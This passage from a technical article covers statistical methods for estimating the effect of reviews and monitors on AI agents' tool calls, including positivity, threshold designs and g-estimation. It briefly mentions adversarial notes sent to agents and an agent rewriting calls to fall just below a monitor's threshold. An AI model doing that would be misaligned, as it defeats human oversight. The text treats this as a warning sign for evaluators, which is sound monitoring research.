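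The coding experiment shows how the number of rollouts limits the length of sequence that can be studied. Each rollout had at most five decision points, and even if all 1,218 usable rollouts had reached the fifth, only about 38 would have received an adversarial note at all five. Rollouts also ended as soon as the agent succeeded, reported a problem with the tests or broke a rule, so an HR-MSM for this experiment would have to account for notes that the agent never had a chance to receive.

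## When the agent's state decides whether an intervention can happen

The harness can't always randomize whether to intervene, because the rollout may have ended or a safety rule may require a review regardless. Such restrictions violate positivity. According to *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025), violations appear in practice as nearly deterministic assignment rules or very rare treatment sequences. The reason for the restriction determines what an analyst can still estimate.

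| Situation | Example | Assignment probability | What the log can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intervention is impossible in some states | Reviewers can check database writes but not lookups | 0 in those states | Effects where it was possible, and effects of rules that intervene only there |
| A monitor always triggers it in some states | Every refund above 500 dollars gets a review | 1 in those states | No effect in those states, except close to the monitor's threshold |
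| The probability is extreme | 98% of flagged calls get a review | Close to 0 or 1 | Every effect in principle, but with very little data for some |
| The agent makes the choice itself | The agent reruns its tests when it is unsure | Unknown | An effect only if the log contains everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome |

### Effects where the intervention was possible

The availability indicator $I_t$ equals 1 if the design allows the intervention at decision point $t$, and 0 if it rules it out. An analyst who keeps only the available decision points can use the methods for single interventions unchanged, and estimates

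$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_t(1)-Y_t(0)\mid I_t=1\,\right]$$

In the numerical example from the background section, where only proposed writes can get a review, this effect is 0.5 on the score at the same step. The estimator in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* multiplies each decision point's contribution by $I_t$, so unavailable points drop out and positivity has to hold only at available ones. The paper justifies this restriction by arguing that no other effect can be identified from the data without further modelling, and that intervening at unavailable points would be inappropriate anyway. The second reason depends on the restriction being permanent. If the shop has no reviewers at night but plans to hire some, it needs to know the effect of a review at night, and the daytime estimate may not apply.

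Sawarni and colleagues include availability in their definition of a decision point, counting only proposed tool calls or failed code submissions. In their coding experiment, if the agent's action gave no opportunity for a note, they left that checkpoint empty and did not renumber the later ones. The effect at the fifth checkpoint therefore applies only to rollouts that were still running and had just failed for the fifth time.

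Availability also affects averages over time. If an analyst fits one constant effect to all decision points, each decision point counts in proportion to how often the intervention was available there. Suppose a review adds 2 percentage points to the success rate at the start of a task, where it is possible in 90% of rollouts, and 12 near the end, where it is possible in 10%. The fitted constant is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 percentage points, while the simple average is 7.

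The harness has to determine whether an intervention is available before it draws the assignment. If the reviewer is offline before the draw, the review is unavailable, but a timeout after the draw counts as a failed intervention.

### Rules that intervene whenever possible

Loewinger and colleagues don't know of a sound way to extend the effect among available steps to windows of two or more steps. Keeping only the windows in which every step was available would select windows by something the review affected, because an earlier review changes whether the agent proposes a write later. Loewinger and colleagues also rule out neural-network methods such as causal transformers, because these estimate the effects of fixed treatment sequences and need positivity throughout.

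They compare rules instead of fixed assignments. At each step of the window, the harness follows one of two rules:

$$d^{(0)}=0 \quad\text{(never intervene)}, \qquad d^{(1)}=I_t \quad\text{(intervene whenever possible)}$$

The experiment can produce data for both, because neither requires an intervention where the design forbids one. For a window of one step, the difference between the rules has a simple relation to the effect among available steps:

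$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y_t(d^{(1)})-Y_t(d^{(0)})\mid V\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[Y_t(1)-Y_t(0)\mid V,\,I_t=1\right]\;P(I_t=1\mid V)$$

$V$ again stands for features recorded before the window's first assignment. The two rules do the same thing at unavailable steps, so those steps add zero to the average difference. In the numerical example, half of all steps are writes, so the effect of 0.5 among writes becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 over all steps. Loewinger and colleagues compare this to the distinction in clinical trials between the effect of taking a drug and the effect of being assigned to it, and they recommend reporting both figures.

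With two steps there are four combinations of rules. In the numerical example, their mean scores at the later step are as follows.

| Where the harness reviews any proposed write | Mean score |
|---|---|
| At neither step | 0.825 |
| At the earlier step only | 2.175 |
| At the later step only | 1.025 |
| At both steps | 2.475 |

The opportunity for an earlier review adds 2.175 − 0.825 = 1.35. The agent proposes a write at only half of the earlier steps, so this increase is half of 2.7, the effect of reviewing a write when nobody reviews the next step.

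The opportunity for a later review adds 0.2 without an earlier opportunity and 0.3 with one. The difference arises because the earlier opportunity raises the share of later steps with a write from 40% to 60%. Each review of a later write adds 0.5 in either case, so the two reviews don't reinforce each other. In the experiment, a coin flip decides whether earlier writes are reviewed, so the share is 50% and the single-step figure is 0.25.

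### Estimating the effects of rules

The estimating equation resembles the one for a history-restricted model in which every step is eligible, but it has an additional sum over the combinations of rules $\mathbf{d}=(d_{t-k+1},\ldots,d_t)$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=k}^{T_i}\sum_{\mathbf{d}}\; h\,M\left[\prod_{j=t-k+1}^{t}\frac{1\{A_{ij}=d_j(H_{ij})\}}{P(A_{ij}\mid H_{ij})}\right]\Big\{Y_{it}-m(t,\mathbf{d},V_{it};\beta)\Big\}=0$$

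The indicator $1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the assignment matches what the rule prescribes for that history. At an unavailable step, both rules prescribe no intervention, and no intervention has probability 1, so the step matches both rules and leaves the weight unchanged. A window with no writes therefore counts for all four combinations. The software of Loewinger and colleagues makes one copy of each window per combination and solves the equation, which takes about ten seconds for more than 100,000 trials.

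The next table shows the calculation for "at the earlier step only" in the numerical example. The harness must have reviewed any write at the earlier step and no write at the later one.

| Earlier step | Later step | Share of all windows | Weight | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No write | No write | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| No write | Unreviewed write | 0.10 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Reviewed write | No write | 0.05 | 2 | 2.25 |
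| Reviewed write | Unreviewed write | 0.10 | 4 | 4.00 |

Multiplying the last three columns and adding the results gives 0 + 0.35 + 0.225 + 1.6 = 2.175, as it should. The calculation uses 55% of the windows, compared with 25% when a fair coin decides at every step. The extra windows don't make the comparison between rules much more precise, because a window with no writes contributes the same score to each rule.

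Rollouts that end early can be handled the same way, because no intervention is possible after the end. In the earlier example of adversarial notes, a rollout stops as soon as the agent breaks the rule. Under "send a note whenever possible", rollouts that break the rule after the first note have a weight of 2 and contribute 0.5 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 to the violation rate. Rollouts that continue after the first note and get a second one make up 18.75% of all rollouts and have a weight of 4. A sixth of them break the rule, which contributes another 0.125. The total is 37.5%, which is the correct rate. Using only the rollouts that received both notes would give 17%.

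### What an opportunity is worth

The effect of a rule such as "review whenever possible" depends on how often a review is possible. Suppose reviewing a write raises success by 10 points for two different agents, but one proposes writes at 20% of its steps and the other at 60%. Averaged over all steps, the rule raises success by 2 points for the first agent and 6 for the second, although the reviewer is equally useful to both. These averages are what a team needs to predict what the rule will achieve, but comparing reviewers requires the effect among only the steps where a review is possible.

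A nonzero average difference between two rules still shows that the intervention affects the outcome of at least some rollouts. Suppose it didn't, so that each rollout would have the same outcome under any sequence of assignments in the window. Then every rule would lead to the same outcomes, whatever sequences it produced, and the average difference between any two rules would be zero. This holds even if reviews change how often the agent proposes writes, as long as that doesn't affect the outcome.

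Loewinger and colleagues advise experimenters to avoid this complication where they can by allowing the intervention at every step, unless the question concerns particular states. The analyst can still restrict the analysis to writes later. If the reviewer could also check lookups, excluding lookups from the experiment saves reviews, but the analyst is left with the effects of opportunities for review.

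### Simulations and a mouse experiment

To test the estimator, Loewinger and colleagues simulated the numerical example 1,000 times for each combination of sample size and number of trials. The main results cover 10, 30 and 100 subjects with 50 or 500 trials each. The estimates showed no bias, and the 95% intervals had close to their stated coverage, with the HC3 correction in small samples. These conditions favoured the method because the model had a separate mean for every combination of rules and the assignment probability was always 1/2 at available steps. They also simulated the earlier case in which feedback makes two groups' averages equal, with 500 trials per animal. The averages over all trials were almost identical, but the sequence effects were nonzero only in the group that responded to the laser.

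Loewinger and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment that Markowitz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. The experiment tested whether releasing dopamine in one part of the brain could teach mice to adopt a particular pose more often. A program recognised poses from video while a mouse moved freely, and a laser triggered the dopamine release on a random selection of the occasions when the mouse adopted the target pose. The experiment covered six target poses. A control group received laser light that could not activate the nerve cells. Markowitz and colleagues pooled the poses, compared whole sessions with and without the laser, and reported a positive effect.

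When Loewinger and colleagues made this whole-session comparison separately for each pose, they found no significant effect for any of them. Comparing rules over short windows gave a different picture:

- In a window of three trials, they compared one opportunity for stimulation with none. The effect on the odds of taking up the pose soon afterwards was significantly lower in the treated group than in the control group for five of the six poses, at one or more of the three positions in the window. The comparison among available trials, which looks at a single stimulation, found a significant difference for one pose.
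- In a window of five trials, they compared one, two and three opportunities with none, in treated animals only. The odds rose with the number of opportunities, and at least one of the increases was significant for four poses. The single-stimulation comparison found nothing.

The results have opposite signs, but they are compatible because the laser also made the pose more likely in control animals, perhaps by heating the brain. The rise among treated animals is therefore not by itself evidence of learning from dopamine. The lower effect relative to controls is also hard to interpret. Loewinger and colleagues warn that the groups build up different treatment histories in such a design, so subtracting one group's effect from the other's doesn't cleanly remove the laser's side effects. Markowitz and colleagues told them that a drop in the target pose seemed consistent with their own finding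 that the animals explored more right after stimulation.

The whole-session comparison may also have found no effect for reasons other than feedback. Splitting the data by pose reduces the power of each test, and the reanalysis included animals that the original analysis had left out. The sequence comparisons gave more significant results than chance would likely produce, since 18 independent comparisons with no real effects would give about one. These data, all from animals, show that short windows can reveal effects that whole-session averages miss, but they don't indicate the size or direction of effects on AI agents.

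*Causal Inference in the Closed-Loop* (Levis, Loewinger and Pereira, 2024), the conference version of this work, proposes the same rules for questions about timing, such as whether two consecutive stimulations have a larger effect than two separated by a gap. For an agent, the rule "review any write at the next two steps" would replace "review the next two steps".

### Interventions that a monitor always triggers

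A monitor is a program or model that scores each proposed action and triggers an intervention when the score is high enough. If it triggers a review for every flagged action and no others, each action's probability of review is 0 or 1, so there is no randomization to separate the effect of a review from the riskiness of the actions.

If the monitor decides whether to review some calls and the rest are reviewed at random, the analyst can still compare rules that match the monitor's decisions on the calls it controls. For example, if large refunds are always reviewed, there is no data for "never review". But there is data for both "review only large refunds" and "review everything", and the difference between their outcomes is the effect of the randomized reviews.

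To estimate the effect of the monitor's own interventions, the experimenter has to change the design so that the harness withholds a small share of the triggered interventions at random. The effect is then estimated by comparing flagged calls where the intervention was withheld with flagged calls where it went ahead. The harness also adds a few interventions at calls the monitor did not flag, to test whether the monitor misses calls where intervening would help.

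The price is precision. With $N$ decision points and an outcome with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the estimated effect is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\times\frac{1}{e(1-e)}$$

The table shows the second factor, and the number of flagged calls needed for a standard error of 5 percentage points when $\sigma=0.5$.

| Probability of intervening at a flagged call | Variance factor $1/(e(1-e))$ | Flagged calls needed | Interventions withheld |
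|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 625 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 1,111 | 111 |
| 0.95 | 21.1 | 2,105 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 101.0 | 10,101 | 101 |

The factors are the same for unflagged calls that get a review with probability 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01. Because unflagged calls are usually much more common, their estimates stay more precise at low rates. If the monitor flags 1,000 of 10,000 calls, changing 5% of the assignments in each group gives standard errors of 7.3 points for flagged calls and 2.4 points for unflagged calls.

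The last column matters most when the intervention protects someone. A lower withholding rate spreads the risk over a longer period, but once the rate is below about 20%, lowering it further hardly reduces the total harm. If each review raises the success rate by 20 points, withholding 105 reviews causes about 21 additional failures, and withholding 101 causes about 20. To reduce the harm further, the experimenter has to accept a less precise estimate. Accepting a standard error of 10 points instead of 5 cuts the number of withheld reviews to a quarter.

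Some calls are too dangerous to leave unreviewed even once, such as one that would delete the only copy of a customer's records. The experimenter can review every irreversible call and randomise reviews only for reversible ones, but the estimate then covers only reversible calls. Alternatively, the experiment can run in a simulated environment, where the harness can withhold half of all reviews and restore the database afterwards. As with replay, the estimate then depends on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones.

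The experimenter can estimate the effect for reversible calls both in production and in the simulation. If the estimates agree, the simulation's estimate for irreversible calls becomes more credible, though it could still be wrong.

### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

Sometimes the experiment is already over, and the log contains assignment probabilities such as 0.98. Positivity holds, but the few calls that received the unlikely assignment get very large weights. The common remedies all reduce those weights, but most also change which effect is being estimated.

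Suppose half of all calls are risky and get a review with probability 0.98, while the other half are ordinary and get one with probability 0.5. Reviews raise the success rate of risky calls from 50% to 70%. Ordinary calls succeed 80% of the time with or without a review. The average effect over all calls is 10 percentage points, but estimating it requires weighting each unreviewed risky call by 1/0.02 = 50.

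The most common form of weight trimming replaces any weight above a limit with the limit itself. With a limit of 10, risky calls make up only a sixth of the weighted unreviewed group, when they should make up half. This raises the group's weighted success rate from 65% to 75%. Reviewed calls also have a weighted success rate of 75%, so the estimated effect is zero. The estimate is stable, but it is wrong for the original question and doesn't answer another useful one. An analyst who trims should report results for several limits. If the results change a lot, the large weights matter and no limit is safe.

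Another option is to drop histories with extreme probabilities, such as those below 0.05 or above 0.95. In the example, this leaves only ordinary calls, for which the estimate of zero is correct. The analyst then has to say that the estimate excludes the risky calls, the only ones that reviews help. Overlap weights reduce the influence of extreme histories gradually, by weighting each history in proportion to $e(1-e)$. Risky calls then have a weight of 0.0196 and ordinary ones 0.25, and the effect is 0.20 × 0.0196 / 0.2696, or about 1.5 points. This estimate describes the calls for which the assignment was most uncertain, which may not be the calls the shop cares about.

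### Small changes to the assignment probability

An analyst can also ask what would happen if the harness intervened a little more or less often than it did. An incremental change multiplies the odds of intervening by a factor $\delta$, so that the probability becomes

$$e_\delta(H_t)=\frac{\delta\,e(H_t)}{\delta\,e(H_t)+1-e(H_t)}$$

A probability of 0 stays 0 and a probability of 1 stays 1, so this effect needs no positivity at all.

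In the example, halving the odds ($\delta=1/2$) lowers the review probability from 0.98 to 0.961 for risky calls and from 0.5 to 0.333 for ordinary ones. The shop would run about 9 fewer reviews per 100 calls. The success rate would fall by 0.5 × 0.019 × 20 = 0.2 percentage points, because few of the lost reviews concern risky calls. The weights are now ratios of new to old probabilities, and the largest is 0.0392/0.02 = 1.96, compared with 50 before. When the odds are halved or doubled, the weight at a single decision point can never exceed 2.

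This answers a practical question about the review budget, but not whether reviews of risky calls are worth having. Each of those reviews raises success by 20 points, but a reader who saw only the loss of 0.2 points might conclude that the reviews hardly matter. The weights also multiply over a whole rollout, so changing the odds at ten decision points can still give a rollout a weight of up to 1,024, though most weights will be far smaller.

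### Violations that arise during a rollout

Positivity can hold at the start of a rollout and fail later because of an earlier intervention. For example, an early review may lead the agent to propose a refund that always gets a review. *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (2025) explains why the usual remedies fail here. Weighting by information from the start of the rollout can't remove a violation that occurs later. Dropping the rollouts with such a violation selects on an event that the early review influenced, which risks collider bias.

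According to the paper, more successful approaches change the policy at each step depending on the history so far. For instance, the analyst can compare two policies that both keep the original assignment whenever its probability is extreme. Otherwise, one always intervenes and the other never does. All rollouts stay in the analysis, including those with the large refund. The availability-respecting rules work the same way, with "extreme" meaning a probability of zero. The comparison gives the effect of changing only the assignments whose probability was not extreme, and an early review can affect how many of these there are.

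Sequences can also be too rare even when no single probability is alarming. *Treatment persistence drives estimator performance in longitudinal causal inference* (2026), a simulation study, examines treatments that tend to continue once started. Suppose a harness tosses a fair coin for the first call and then repeats its previous assignment with probability 0.99. Over ten calls, about 46% of rollouts get a review every time and 46% never get one, so the log is excellent for comparing "always" with "never". But only about one rollout in 21,000 gets a review at the fifth call and no other. If the harness tossed an independent fair coin for every call, each of these sequences would occur in one rollout out of 1,024. It is therefore worth counting how many rollouts followed each sequence of interest before the analysis.

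### Comparisons at a monitor's threshold

If a monitor reviewed every call with a score above 0.80 and no others, the analyst can compare calls just above the threshold with calls just below it. A call with a score of 0.81 is probably similar to one with 0.79, but the monitor reviewed only the first. This is a regression discontinuity design.

Suppose the success rate of unreviewed calls falls from 72% at a score of 0.70 to 62% at the threshold, and that of reviewed calls falls from 71% at the threshold to 66% at 0.90. The gap at the threshold is 9 points. Comparing the averages of the two ranges gives only 68.5% − 67% = 1.5 points, because riskier calls fail more often. The analyst therefore fits a line or curve on each side of the threshold and measures the gap between them at the threshold.

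The estimate is the effect for calls that score about 0.80. It is useful for deciding whether to move the threshold slightly, but a review could do much more or much less for a call that scores 0.99. The method also assumes that nothing else changes at 0.80. It fails if the harness switches to a stronger model for flagged calls, or if the agent can see its score and rewrites a call until it falls just below the threshold. An unusual number of calls just below the threshold would be a warning sign. Language models used as monitors often give round scores, so many calls may score exactly 0.80 and very few 0.79.

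An advantage of such monitors is that their scores can vary between runs. If the harness has saved everything the monitor read, the analyst can rerun the monitor 100 times on the same call. If 37 of those runs flag the call, the original assignment probability was about 0.37, and the analyst can use ordinary inverse probability weighting. This only helps for calls on which the runs disagree, because a call that all 100 runs flag still has a probability too close to 1.

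### The agent's own choices

Developers may want to know whether it helps when an agent checks its own work, for example by rerunning its tests. The agent chooses when to make this intervention, and it tends to check when a step is hard. Suppose 30% of steps are hard, and the agent checks 80% of those and 10% of the easy ones. Checking raises success at hard steps from 40% to 50%, while easy steps succeed 90% of the time either way. Checking at every step instead of never would therefore raise the average success rate by 3 points. But in the log, the success rate is 59% after a check and 86% without one, so checking appears to lower success by 27 points.

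If the log records what makes a step hard, the analyst can estimate the probability of a check from the history and weight by it. Loewinger and colleagues developed their two-step version of AIPW for experiments that randomise but don't record the probabilities. Its bias depends on the product of the errors in the estimated probabilities and the predictions, so it can be small even if both are somewhat inaccurate. The method doesn't remove confounding by something missing from the log. Sawarni and colleagues include an unobserved agent state in the causal diagram for their experiments, but it doesn't confound their estimates because reviews are randomised. When the agent decides whether to review, the same state can influence both that decision and the outcome.

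With a language model, resampling can remove part of the problem. The model draws its next words at random, with probabilities that depend on the text before them. If the harness has saved all of that text, it can repeat the decision many times and count how often the agent checks. But most agents write out some reasoning before they act. If the harness resamples from before the reasoning, the probability may be well away from 0 and 1, say 0.4, but the reasoning confounds the comparison. An agent that has just noticed a flaw in its code is more likely to run the tests and also more likely to repair the code. Resampling from after the reasoning removes this confounding, but an agent that has just written "I should run the tests" will do so almost every time, so the probability is close to 1.

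Randomising an instruction avoids both problems. At each eligible step, the harness randomly either asks the agent to check its work or sends a neutral message. Suppose the agent checks at 80% of the steps with the request and 30% of those without it, and the success rate is 64% with the request and 60% without it. The request then raises success by 4 percentage points. Under the instrumental-variable assumptions, a check raises success by 4 / (0.8 − 0.3) = 8 points at the steps where the agent checks only because it was asked. This requires that the request affects success only through the check and never discourages one. The first condition is doubtful if the request also makes the agent write more careful code. The estimate also excludes steps where the agent would check without being asked, and a check may help more at those steps.

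Alternatively, the harness can toss a coin to decide whether to run the tests itself and show the agent the results. This doesn't require assumptions about how a request works, but it measures the value of test results that the agent did not ask for. An agent that runs the tests because it suspects a particular mistake may make better use of the results.

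## Estimating what a different intervention policy would achieve

The shop's log comes from an experiment that reviewed calls at random, but the shop won't review at random once the experiment ends. It wants to know how often tasks would succeed under a rule such as "review every cancellation and nothing else", and how much higher that success rate would be than with no reviews (the policy gain). Estimating what one policy would achieve from data collected under another is called off-policy evaluation.

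### Why weighting fails over long rollouts

The obvious method uses only the rollouts in which the coin tosses matched the rule at every decision point, and weights each one by the inverse probability of its tosses. As with long treatment sequences, hardly any rollouts match. With ten fair coin tosses per rollout, about two of 2,280 would. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name in reinforcement learning, the "curse of horizon".

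Several methods shorten or replace the product of weights, but they don't suit agents well. Per-decision weighting, the method for events within the next few steps, doesn't help when the only score comes at the end of the rollout. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that it does not always reduce the variance even when there are earlier scores. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) leaves "negligible" states out of the product. The shop could use this method to ignore the coin tosses for lookups, but only if reviewing a lookup changes nothing, which is what the experiment is meant to test. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* replaces the product with a ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. This requires states that recur, but an agent's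 complete history rarely does.

### The blip model

A structural nested mean model (SNMM) avoids the product by assuming a formula for the blip, which is the effect of one intervention at a given history under a stated continuation policy. James Robins developed these models for treatments that doctors give repeatedly. Every rollout helps estimate the formula's coefficients, so no rollout has to follow the rule from beginning to end.

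Sawarni and colleagues use the linear form

$$b(h;\pi) = f(h)'\,\beta_{s(h)}(\pi)$$

where $f(h)$ is a list of features of the history and $s(h)$ is the phase of the task. Each phase can have its own coefficients. If the features are the number 1 and an indicator for cancellations, coefficients of 0.01 and 0.06 mean that a review adds 1 percentage point to the success rate for most calls and 7 points for cancellations.

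In the customer-support experiment, the model has 24 features, including the 16 tools, earlier errors and whether an earlier review changed a proposal. There are four phases:

- before the agent has identified the customer
- after that, but before it has successfully looked up an order or product
- after that, but before its first successful write
- after the first successful write

That makes 96 coefficients for each continuation policy. They describe only how much a review changes the expected outcome. The model requires no assumptions about how hard the task is or what the agent will do next.

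The formula works in percentage points although the outcome is binary, so an estimated success rate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A model on the log-odds scale would prevent this. But *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (Vansteelandt and Joffe, 2014) shows that with such a model, the analyst must also model the outcome and the distribution of later histories, which for an agent would mean predicting its conversations.

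### Fitting the model backwards

G-estimation, the usual way to fit an SNMM, starts at the end of the rollout. Suppose each rollout has two calls, we flip a fair coin for each call to decide whether to review it, and the two reviews catch some of the same mistakes.

| First call | Second call | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | Not reviewed | 50% |
| Not reviewed | Reviewed | 70% |
| Reviewed | Not reviewed | 65% |
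| Reviewed | Reviewed | 70% |

No reviews follow the second call, so a simple comparison gives the blip for that call. Reviewing the second call adds 20 points if the first call was not reviewed and 5 points if it was. The analyst then subtracts the matching effect from the outcome of every rollout in which the second call was reviewed. On average, the corrected outcomes equal the outcomes that would have occurred if nobody had reviewed the second call.

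The analyst can now move back to the first call. Rollouts with a reviewed first call succeed 67.5% of the time, which the correction lowers to 65%. The other rollouts succeed 60% of the time, which the correction lowers to 50%. The difference between the corrected rates, 15 points, is the blip of the first review when no review follows. The uncorrected difference, 7.5 points, is the blip when the second review is still assigned by coin flip.

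In this small example, the analyst could have read the 15 points from the table. In a rollout with ten calls, there is hardly any data for "no later reviews", but the subtraction still works. The analyst estimates the effects of the last phase, subtracts them from the outcomes, then moves back one phase and repeats.

For a general policy $\pi$, the corrected outcome at decision point $t$ is

$$U_t = Y - \sum_{j>t}\{A_j-\pi(H_j)\}\,b(H_j;\pi)$$

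The formula adjusts only for later calls where the harness and the policy differ. It subtracts the blip if the harness reviewed the call and the policy would not have, and it adds the blip if the policy would have reviewed the call and the harness did not.

### The moment condition

The true coefficients satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\{A_t-e(H_t)\}\,f(H_t)\,\big\{U_t-A_t\,b(H_t;\pi)-r(H_t)\big\}\Big]=0$$

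Once the analyst has also removed the effect of the current review, reviewed and unreviewed calls with the same history should have the same expected outcome. G-estimation chooses the coefficients that make this hold on average for each feature. Because the blip model is linear, finding these coefficients only requires solving linear equations.

The function $r(H_t)$ predicts the corrected outcome from the history and is used to reduce noise. Sawarni and colleagues build it from two cross-fitted parts. Boosted trees predict the final outcome, and ridge regressions, which shrink their coefficients towards zero, predict the later corrections.

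Errors in these predictions don't bias the coefficients. The centred assignment $A_t-e(H_t)$ has mean zero given any history, so any error that depends only on the history cancels on average. Centring protects a least-squares fit for the same reason.

The protection is weaker without known probabilities. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (Lewis and Syrgkanis, 2020) developed the version of g-estimation that Sawarni and colleagues adapted. It was designed for data in which the analyst must also estimate how treatments were assigned. In its error bound, the error in the predicted treatment is multiplied by the errors in the other predictions, so moderate errors in both do little harm. In a randomised experiment, the error in the predicted treatment is zero because the assignment probabilities are known. Neither version protects against a wrong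 formula for the blip.

### From blips to the value of a policy

With the fitted blips, the estimated value of a policy is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[Y_i+\sum_t\{\pi(H_{it})-A_{it}\}\,\hat b(H_{it};\pi)\Big]$$

Each rollout contributes its observed outcome plus a correction at every decision point where the policy and the coin disagree.

The formula replaces the experiment's coin tosses with the policy one decision point at a time, starting from the last. When it reaches decision point $t$, the policy already sets all later assignments, but coin tosses still set the earlier ones, so the histories at $t$ are the ones in the log. Changing the assignment at $t$ changes the expected outcome by the blip, which includes the effects on all later calls. The log can therefore be used to evaluate a policy that would have produced quite different rollouts.

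For example, suppose a successful rollout ($Y=1$) has three decision points, and the coin flips assigned reviews at points 1 and 3. The fitted blips for the never-intervene policy are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04. Under that policy neither review would have happened, so we subtract their blips and get a corrected outcome of 1 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.91. We don't subtract the 0.02 because point 2 had no review, which is already what the policy prescribes.

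The correction removes the average effect of reviews at histories like this rollout's, so only the mean corrected outcome over all rollouts estimates the policy's value. The figure of 0.91 is not this rollout's chance of success without reviews, since the same rollout would have had a corrected outcome of −0.09 if it had failed. The correction also doesn't reconstruct how this rollout would have gone without the review at point 1, because the agent might then have made different calls and point 3 might never have occurred.

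In the two-call example, the average success rate in the experiment is 63.75%. Reviewing the first call adds 15 points and happened in half the rollouts, so removing that effect lowers the average by 7.5 points. Removing the effect of the second reviews lowers it by another 6.25 points, since a quarter of the rollouts gained 20 points from them and a quarter gained 5. The result is 50%, the correct success rate for "never review".

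The policy gain is the difference between two such values. Both calculations use all the rollouts, including those without a cancellation, because even the rule "review only cancellations" requires removing the effects of every other review. Because the observed outcomes $Y_i$ cancel in the difference, the estimated gain depends on them only through the fitted blips, and an error in the blip model directly affects it.

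### Why each policy needs its own fit

A blip depends on the policy followed afterwards, so coefficients fitted for one policy are generally wrong for another. In the example, the first review adds 15 points if nobody reviews the second call, 7.5 if a coin flip decides whether it is reviewed, and nothing if someone always reviews it. Using the blips for "always review" gives the correct value for that policy, 63.75 + 0 + 6.25 = 70%. Reusing the 15 points from "never review" would give 77.5%.

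Sawarni and colleagues therefore refit the model for every policy, using the same rollouts and features. The 49 groups in the phone-assistant experiment require 50 fits per agent, one for each selective policy and one for never reviewing. This takes computing time but no new rollouts. Averaging the blips from the never-reviewing fit over the decision points in a group also gives $\tau(G;\pi_0)$, the effect of a last review.

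One fit is enough if the blips don't depend on the continuation. Lewis and Syrgkanis give the example of a system in which treatments, states and outcomes are linearly related, so treatments neither reinforce nor replace one another. This assumption isn't plausible for reviews that catch the same mistakes.

### What a wrong blip model estimates

Suppose the analyst in the two-call example omits the feature "the first call was reviewed". The model then fits a single blip of 12.5 points for the second call, the average of 20 and 5. The analyst subtracts 12.5 points from every rollout with a reviewed second call, although the correct amount is 20 if the first call was unreviewed and 5 if it was reviewed. As a result, the first call's blip under "never review" is estimated as 7.5 points instead of 15.

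| Policy | True gain over never reviewing | Estimated gain without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Review only the first call | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Review only the second call | 20 points | 12.5 points |
| Review both calls | 20 points | 20 points |

The shop would conclude that it needs both reviews, even though the second alone achieves just as much. More data would make these figures more precise but would not correct them.

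For a single decision, the estimate from a wrong model still has a simple interpretation. Vansteelandt and Joffe show that if the analyst fits one constant effect when the true effect varies, g-estimation gives a weighted average of the true effects. For a yes-or-no treatment, the weights are the overlap weights from the previous section. Sawarni and colleagues similarly say that the coefficients of a misspecified model may be a weighted projection of the true blips, which is the closest approximation the model's formula allows.

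With a changed continuation, this can be too optimistic for earlier decisions. In the example, the true blip for the first call is 15, and the model for that call is a single number, so it could match the blip exactly. The fit gives 7.5 instead because the error in the second call's blip carries over.

The same example shows why agreement with AIPW is weak evidence that the model is right. Under randomised continuation, AIPW gives 7.5 points for the first call and 12.5 for the second, and the faulty model gives the same figures when fitted for that continuation. With a constant assignment probability, a linear fit reproduces the average effect for every group that has its own indicator among the features, however much the effect varies within the group. Sawarni and colleagues report that their two sets of estimates were almost identical for this reason, and warn that this agreement doesn't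 show that the model is right for other continuations.

A more useful check compares the estimated value of a policy with the success rate of the rollouts that followed it. About 570 of 2,280 two-call rollouts would have no reviews, and half of those would succeed, while the faulty model estimates the value of "never review" at 53.75%. The success rate among the 570 has a standard error of about 2 points, so the check might still miss this 3.75-point difference. With ten calls per rollout, almost no rollouts would match the policy. The analyst can also add features that describe earlier interventions and see whether the policy values change.

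The features that describe earlier reviews matter most, because they allow one review to change the estimated value of the next. The model for the phone-assistant experiment includes whether an earlier proposal was assigned to review and whether a review changed an earlier proposal. The customer-support model includes only whether a review changed one. Leaving out assignment may be harmless, because an approved call runs just as it would have without a review, but the model also treats one earlier correction the same as three.

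### Phases, sparse data and feature selection

The analyst can fit one phase at a time only if the agent never returns to an earlier phase. This holds when the phases are split at the first successful write, but not when they are "looking up information" and "changing the database", because an agent may look up another order after a write. The outcomes used to fit the phase treated as last would then still contain the effects of later reviews in the other phase. If the two calls in the example were a write followed by a lookup, the estimate of the write's blip under "never review" would again be 7.5 points instead of 15.

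Several decision points can belong to the same phase and share its coefficients, for example if the agent tries three email addresses before it finds the customer. The analyst can't subtract the effects of the later attempts in advance, because those effects depend on the coefficients still to be estimated. Sawarni and colleagues keep these effects in the phase's equations and solve the equations together. If phases can recur or share coefficients, the analyst can solve the equations for all phases together.

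Sparse data at late checkpoints can also cause errors at all the earlier ones. In the coding experiment, the model has nine features at each of five checkpoints, and the fitting starts at the fifth, which only rollouts with five failed submissions can reach. Lewis and Syrgkanis derive a bound on how errors carry over. It depends on a number $\kappa$, which measures how strongly the randomness in one treatment is correlated with later treatments. For a process with five steps, the bound for the first step is about 1.9 times that for the last if $\kappa=0.5$, but 31 times if $\kappa=2$. When independent coin flips determine which calls are reviewed, this correlation arises only because a review changes which calls the agent proposes later and how many.

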